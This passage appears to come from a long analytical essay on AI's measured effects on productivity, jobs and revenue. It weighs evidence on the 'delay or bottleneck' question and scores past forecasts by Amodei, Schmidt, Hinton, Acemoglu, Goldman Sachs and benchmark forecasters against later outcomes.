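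| Type of tool | Organisations that looked into it | Organisations that ran a pilot | Organisations that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbots | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Custom or task-specific tools | 60% | 20% | 5% |

The famous 95% figure covers every organisation outside the 5% in the bottom row, including the 80% that never tried a custom tool. Of the 20% that ran a pilot, a quarter succeeded, so the failure rate among organisations that tried was 75%.

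The definition of success was also demanding, because users or executives had to say that the tool had made a marked and lasting difference to productivity or profit. A tool that saved the retailer's staff an hour a week would probably have counted as a failure, as would a pilot still under way. A success rate of one in four is also hard to reconcile with other figures in the report, which put the rate at about two-thirds when companies worked with an outside supplier and one-third when they built a tool themselves.

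General chatbots did far better than custom tools, and four out of five chatbot pilots succeeded. But a company can introduce a chatbot by buying subscriptions, while a custom tool usually has to change how a department works. According to the report, chatbots help individuals more than they help company profits. Its figures are reasonable evidence that many companies struggled to profit from custom AI in early 2025, but they don't support the claim that 95% of attempts fail.

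### The national figures

A small effect on national productivity is what the Danish time savings would lead one to expect. The 11 occupations that Humlum and Vestergaard studied account for about 20% of all hours and earnings in Denmark. If every worker in them saved 3% of their time and turned all of it into extra output, national output would rise by roughly

$$0.20 \times 3\% = 0.6\%$$

Spread over two years, that is 0.3% a year, assuming complete pass-through. Actual pass-through seems to be much lower, and not everyone in these occupations used a chatbot. Agents could save much more time, but they are newer and fewer people use them.

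Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) find in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* that U.S. productivity has been notably above its pre-pandemic trend since late 2022, about when ChatGPT appeared. A small group of industries accounts for most of the gains. Productivity has grown faster in industries that use more AI, but AI use explains little of the overall improvement.

Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a review published in November, though they had done most of the analysis in June. They judge that AI has had small effects on national productivity so far, and that the recent improvement in productivity probably began for reasons that predate generative AI. They still expect large and lasting effects eventually.

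AI has had a much clearer effect on investment. Carollo and colleagues describe a surge in spending on data centres and their chips, large enough to push up some prices. Building a data centre adds to national output immediately, whether or not the models it runs make anyone more productive. Strong economic growth during an AI boom is therefore weak evidence that people are getting more done with AI.

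### Delay or a lasting bottleneck?

One explanation is that the gains are delayed because firms are still preparing to use AI well. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (International Center for Law & Economics, 2026) explains that redesigning processes and training staff takes time and money but produces nothing that statisticians count as output, so measured productivity growth often slows at first. It speeds up later, when the preparation begins to raise output. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve.

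Suppose 100 employees at the retailer handle 5,000 complaints a week. For a year, five of them stop handling complaints to write down the company's unwritten rules and teach an agent to follow them. The other 95 handle 4,750 complaints a week, so measured productivity falls by 5%, even though the company now has a useful set of rules. The next year, all 100 employees handle complaints again and, with the agent's help, get through 5,500 a week. Measured productivity is now 10% above where it started, but no one deducts the previous year's work from that gain.

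How long the dip should last is unclear. In a speech published by the San Francisco Fed (2026), its president, Mary Daly, pointed out that electricity took nearly 100 years from Michael Faraday's early experiments to boost productivity growth. If the wait can be that long, national figures won't soon show which of the two explanations is right, but the explanations differ on what should happen inside firms.

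| What to look at | If the problem is delay | If the problem is a lasting bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| The same tool over time | Gains grow as people learn and reorganise | Gains level off |
| A better model for an early step | Helps more once the firm has reorganised | Adds little to finished output |
| Steps that people still do | Queues shrink as the firm adapts | Queues remain |
| Firms that have reorganised | Pull ahead of the others | Gain little more than the others |

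Evidence from coding suggests that productivity gains grow more from better models than from practice. Demirer and colleagues followed developers who started using autocomplete in its first three weeks. After an initial burst of activity, the gain in commits stayed flat for the rest of 2022, when the underlying model didn't change. The gain among early Claude Code users fell at first and then levelled off, but rose sharply when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. If learning were the main source of improvement, both groups should have kept improving gradually. But the evidence covers well under a year and measures commits, whereas a firm might need several years to reorganise how it reviews and releases software.

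The best direct evidence of a bottleneck is the longer reviews that Chen and Stratton found and the steady decline in gains from lines of code to releases. But neither shows that the bottleneck will last. The gain in releases rose from 10% with autocomplete to 20% with interactive agents, apparently because the newer tools helped with later steps. If agents become good enough for companies to trust their reviews, code review may stop being a bottleneck.

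The evidence from the Chinese shops suggests that gains can come quickly when someone else does the preparation. Their platform had the AI running inside the sellers' software within months, and Barwick and colleagues found large gains in data that end in July 2025. This fits the idea that gains are missing elsewhere because businesses have not reorganised, and it is hard to reconcile with the view that gains must always take decades.

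The Danish evidence is harder to interpret. Humlum and Vestergaard think the workplaces they studied may be in the dip of a J-curve, since employers were investing in training and creating new tasks without any visible return. But pay would also stay flat if checking AI's work used up the time it saved, or if employers kept the gains. AI had no more effect on pay in the workplaces that had invested most than in the others. This is weak evidence against the delay explanation, though two years may be too short a test.

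There is currently more direct evidence for bottlenecks than for delay, at least in software, but delay remains plausible for firms that have barely begun to reorganise. The two explanations overlap, because a bottleneck that a firm can remove by retraining reviewers only delays the gains. Bottlenecks outside the firm, such as a regulator's approval process or the limited time people have to try new apps, are harder to remove.

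A good test would follow two groups of software companies that use the same agents for three years. One group would rebuild its review and release process around the agents, and the other would just give them to its developers. If delay is the main problem, the first group should release more software each year, and its lead over the second group should widen. If both groups write several times as much code but their releases stay about 20% or 30% higher, reorganising probably can't remove the bottleneck. The executives' forecast of a 1.4% gain in productivity, which runs to about the end of 2028, provides a rougher test.

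## Which forecasts were too high and which too low

The executives' forecast of a 1.4% productivity gain still has two years to run, but many older forecasts have passed their deadlines. Forecasts of test scores were mostly too low, and those of AI companies' revenue were far too low. Predictions that AI would soon take over particular jobs overestimated how quickly this would happen. Forecasts of economic growth differ by a factor of hundreds, and it is too early to judge most of them.

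### Test scores

Progress in language models surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence. Around the beginning of 2025, the website AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast the best AI scores at the end of that year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared the median forecasts with the results.

| Test | What it asks | Best score at the time | Median forecast | Actual score |
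|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | Professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research problems (human experts' solutions score 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

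The first two rows show two starting scores because OpenAI announced its o3 model while people were still answering. The FrontierMath forecast looks almost perfect partly because of this timing. Before the announcement, the median answer was about 30% below the eventual score, and afterwards it was about 10% above.

These forecasters were also unusually optimistic about AI. Most had some experience in the field, and half expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd scored forecasts from a wider range of people. Todd found that the general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it.

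Todd's forecasts were higher than most, but some were still far too low. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The score was already 40% by the end of 2025, and it reached 94% in September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, Todd predicted 23% for the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% a year before that.

Almost everyone underestimated progress in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd, who had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027, reports that AI seems to have solved such a problem in September 2026.

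The leaders of AI companies were the main group to expect too much, and Todd thinks they were only slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that whatever they said would happen in six months took between six and eighteen. That is a good record for predicting what models can do, but a retailer that stopped hiring because of a forecast can still run into trouble if the predicted capability takes three times as long to arrive.

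### Revenue and adoption

The AI Digest forecasters made their largest error on money. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. (Annualised revenue is what a company would earn in a year at its current monthly rate.)

Forecasters underestimated revenue partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. Epoch AI puts the true figure at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. But many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and it grew about 4.8 times. Even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. The forecasters were also overconfident. Some gave ranges that they thought were 80% likely to contain the answer, but only 58% of those ranges did.

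Forecasts were too low again in 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of the year, and they passed $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario written to show very fast progress, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Todd's forecast this time, $225 billion for the leading companies by December, may have been too high.

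Use at work also grew slightly faster than expected. Most forecasters expected people to do 4% of work tasks with AI's help by the end of 2025, and the actual share was 5.7%.

Revenue is better evidence of usefulness than a test score, because customers have to decide that a model is worth paying for. But revenue doesn't measure how much they gain. A firm may be paying for a trial it will later abandon, or its staff may get far more out of the model than it costs. Sales are also still small relative to a national economy. $100 billion of sales, many of them to customers abroad, equals about 0.3% of the roughly $30 trillion the US economy produces a year. AI companies can therefore beat revenue forecasts while national productivity barely changes.

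### Three predictions about jobs

On 10 March 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve months (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). Most retellings leave out his qualification that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted, make the main design decisions and judge whether the result was secure. He said AI would make programmers more productive until it could do those things too.

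The longer of Amodei's two deadlines for the 90% figure was September 2025. The table shows the best available estimates from after that date.

| Date | Whose code | Share written by AI | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Anthropic | About 50% | An outside researcher's estimate |
| January 2026 | Most other businesses | 20–40% | Press report |
| January–March 2026 | Customers of DX | 27.4% | Developers' own estimates |
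| April–June 2026 | More than 400 customers of DX | 51.9% | Developers' own estimates |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Over 80% | Company figure |

The first estimate comes from *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, which checked the prediction a little over seven months after Amodei made it. By then Amodei had called it "absolutely true" within Anthropic, but added that it applied to many teams and not uniformly. Redwood thought that AI was writing 90% of merged code (code that becomes part of a shared program) on only a minority of teams. Including single-use scripts would have brought the company's average closer to 90%.

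Fortune (2026) more generously called the prediction largely true of Anthropic, but misstated the deadline as six to nine months. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's merged code by May 2026. So even at Anthropic, which makes the model, the prediction was at least several months late.

The figures for other companies are less certain. For its *AI-assisted engineering Q1 impact report*, DX asked developers how much of their merged code AI had written without major human changes, but few people keep track of who wrote each line. DX also sells software that measures developers' work. Still, the rise to 51.9% in DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026) is probably too large to come from guesswork alone. If that figure is roughly right, Amodei's prediction was badly wrong for the industry as a whole in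 2025 but is now coming true quite fast.

Public records give a much lower number. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) looked at 5,682 widely used open-source projects and found that developers declared some help from AI in 4.13% of saved changes in the first half of 2026. That is a minimum, because many developers use AI without saying so.

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, made a bolder prediction on 10 April 2025. According to SAN's *Former Google CEO predicts AI will replace most programmers in a year*, Schmidt said AI would replace "the vast majority of programmers" within a year. This was plainly wrong. A year later, DX was still surveying developers at hundreds of companies, and in the executives' survey that ended in January 2026, more than 90% reported that AI had had no effect on employment. A prediction that AI would write about half of the code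 would have been more accurate.

The oldest of the three is Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists. Ten years later, radiologists are still in demand, as Jones (2026) points out in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*. That demand is enough to show that the advice was bad, whatever software can now do with an image. The article's most striking figure, that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 600 fewer radiologic technologists than a labour market of its size would normally have, is weaker evidence than it seems. Technologists take the scans, while Hinton's prediction was about interpreting them, which is the radiologists' job.

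### Growth of under 1%, or of 20% a year

Daron Acemoglu's forecast is the easiest to check, because it comes from a short calculation. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Acemoglu estimated how much AI would raise total factor productivity, the output that an economy gets from a given amount of labour and equipment. For small changes, the gain is roughly

$$\text{productivity gain} \approx \text{share of tasks affected} \times \text{average cost saving}$$

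To get the first input, Acemoglu started from an estimate that AI could help with about 20% of work in the US economy, and assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of that within ten years. This gives 4.6% of all tasks. For the second, Acemoglu took a saving of 27% in labour costs, the average from two early experiments, one on writing and the other in customer support. Labour makes up a little over half the cost of these tasks, so the total cost falls by about 14.4%. The result is

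$$0.046 \times 0.144 \approx 0.0066$$

or 0.66% over ten years. Acemoglu then lowered this to about 0.5%, because the experiments had tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn.

Goldman Sachs (2023) had been far more optimistic in *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*. The bank's economists estimated that generative AI could do up to a quarter of current work. They expected it to raise US productivity growth by nearly 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years, once most firms had adopted it. That adds up to about 16%. (They were forecasting output per worker, which isn't quite the same as Acemoglu's measure.)

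Most of the gap comes from the share of tasks. If AI affects 25% of tasks instead of 4.6%, and nothing else changes, Acemoglu's formula gives 3.6% instead of 0.66%. The saving per task accounts for much of the rest. Acemoglu assumed that AI would help people do a task more cheaply. If AI did the task alone at almost no cost, the firm would save all of the labour cost, or about 53% of the total, and the formula would give

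$$0.25 \times 0.53 \approx 0.13$$

This 13% is close to Goldman Sachs's figure, though the bank used a different method, which included displaced workers finding new jobs.

The formula can't produce growth as high as Amodei's forecast. In the January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that sustained growth of 10% to 20% a year may be possible, which would make an economy 2.6 to 6.2 times its original size after ten years. Even if AI did every task in the economy and saved all the labour costs, the formula would give total growth of only 53% over ten years, or a little over 4% a year. The formula is meant for smaller changes than this, but the gap shows that Amodei must be counting on something besides doing today's work more cheaply.

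The extra growth would have to come largely from faster invention. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that within two to four years AI might be as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners across many fields, and compared it to a country of geniuses in a data centre. He gave this level of AI a probability of 70% or 80%. If such a system made a decade's worth of discoveries in a year, the economy could grow much faster than savings on existing tasks would allow. Amodei conceded that the physical world would impose limits. For example, clinical trials would still take time, and people would still have to build factories.

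| Forecast | Share of work affected | Gain after ten years | When people can judge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 4.6% | 0.66% in productivity | 2034 |
| Goldman Sachs | Up to 25% | About 16% in productivity | Ten years after most firms adopt AI |
| Amodei | Eventually all of it | 160% to 520% in total output | No fixed date |

So far the evidence fits Acemoglu's forecast best, since Federal Reserve economists judge that AI has had only small effects on national productivity. But Goldman Sachs expected the gains to follow widespread adoption, and said in late 2023 that a measurable effect on US output might begin in 2027. Growth has not come close to 10% a year, but Amodei's deadline for Nobel-level AI falls between March 2027 and March 2029.

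Acemoglu's forecast could be disproved much sooner than it could be confirmed. A gain of 0.66% over ten years is about 0.07% a year, which is too small to detect in national statistics. An extra 1.5 points a year would be easy to detect, and a few years of it would disprove the forecast if economists could trace it to AI. I also would not expect the forecast's inputs to hold for current agents, because the saving per task comes from models released before 2024 and the 23% figure comes from a study of computer vision.

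The executives forecast a 1.4% gain in three years, twice what Acemoglu expects in ten. But larger savings on single tasks won't raise national productivity much if most of those savings don't lead to more finished output, as has happened in software.

### Why the errors point in opposite directions

Forecasters can extrapolate test scores from past results, and their most common mistake was to distrust the trend. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the fast trend and the older, slower one. The fast trend continued, and those forecasts were too low. There is no comparable record of workplace effects. Epoch AI thinks this is partly why its forecasters did worse on real-world questions, where they underestimated revenue and overestimated how much the public would worry about AI.

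Tests also favour the kinds of task that AI learns fastest. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores ten predictions its author made in January. By August, AI had solved every problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and mathematics was well ahead of the forecast. Nobody had documented an AI agent organising a child's birthday party from start to finish, and planning a wedding for 100 guests was still far off. Unlike a mathematics problem, which has a complete statement and a proof that others can check, a wedding involves suppliers who may not reply and relatives who may change their minds. The author points out that the ten tasks were chosen partly because they were easy to specify, which gives AI an advantage even on this list.

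Claims about jobs usually went wrong when they generalized from a task to an occupation. Writing code is only part of a programmer's work, and the share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much more gets done. Redwood Research guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, Anthropic's engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says that this almost certainly overstates the gain. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median estimate was four times as much output, which the company also considers somewhat high. At DX's customers, the median set of code changes grew from 44 lines to 72 in a year, so some of the extra code is probably unnecessary.

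Company leaders may also generalise too readily from their own companies. Anthropic's engineers get new models early, know them well and work in a company built around using them. Amodei's 90% forecast was much more accurate for Anthropic than for a bank or a retailer. Ordinary users can make a similar mistake about themselves, as did the developers who expected AI to speed them up by 24% but took 19% longer.

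The forecasts that were too high and those that were too low mostly came from different people. The superforecasters who most underestimated test scores weren't the ones predicting the end of programming. But Schmidt made both kinds of prediction in the same speech. City AM's *Former Google CEO warns AI may soon ignore human control* reports that Schmidt expected AI to surpass the best human mathematicians within a year and to replace most programmers. The mathematics prediction was late by months at most, and Schmidt was one of the few people to foresee anything like it. When Schmidt repeated it that July, the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Amodei's record is similar, since Fortune judges Amodei largely accurate about AI's abilities and less accurate about its effects.

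Todd expected too little from the models, but was right to expect little change in the wider economy so far.
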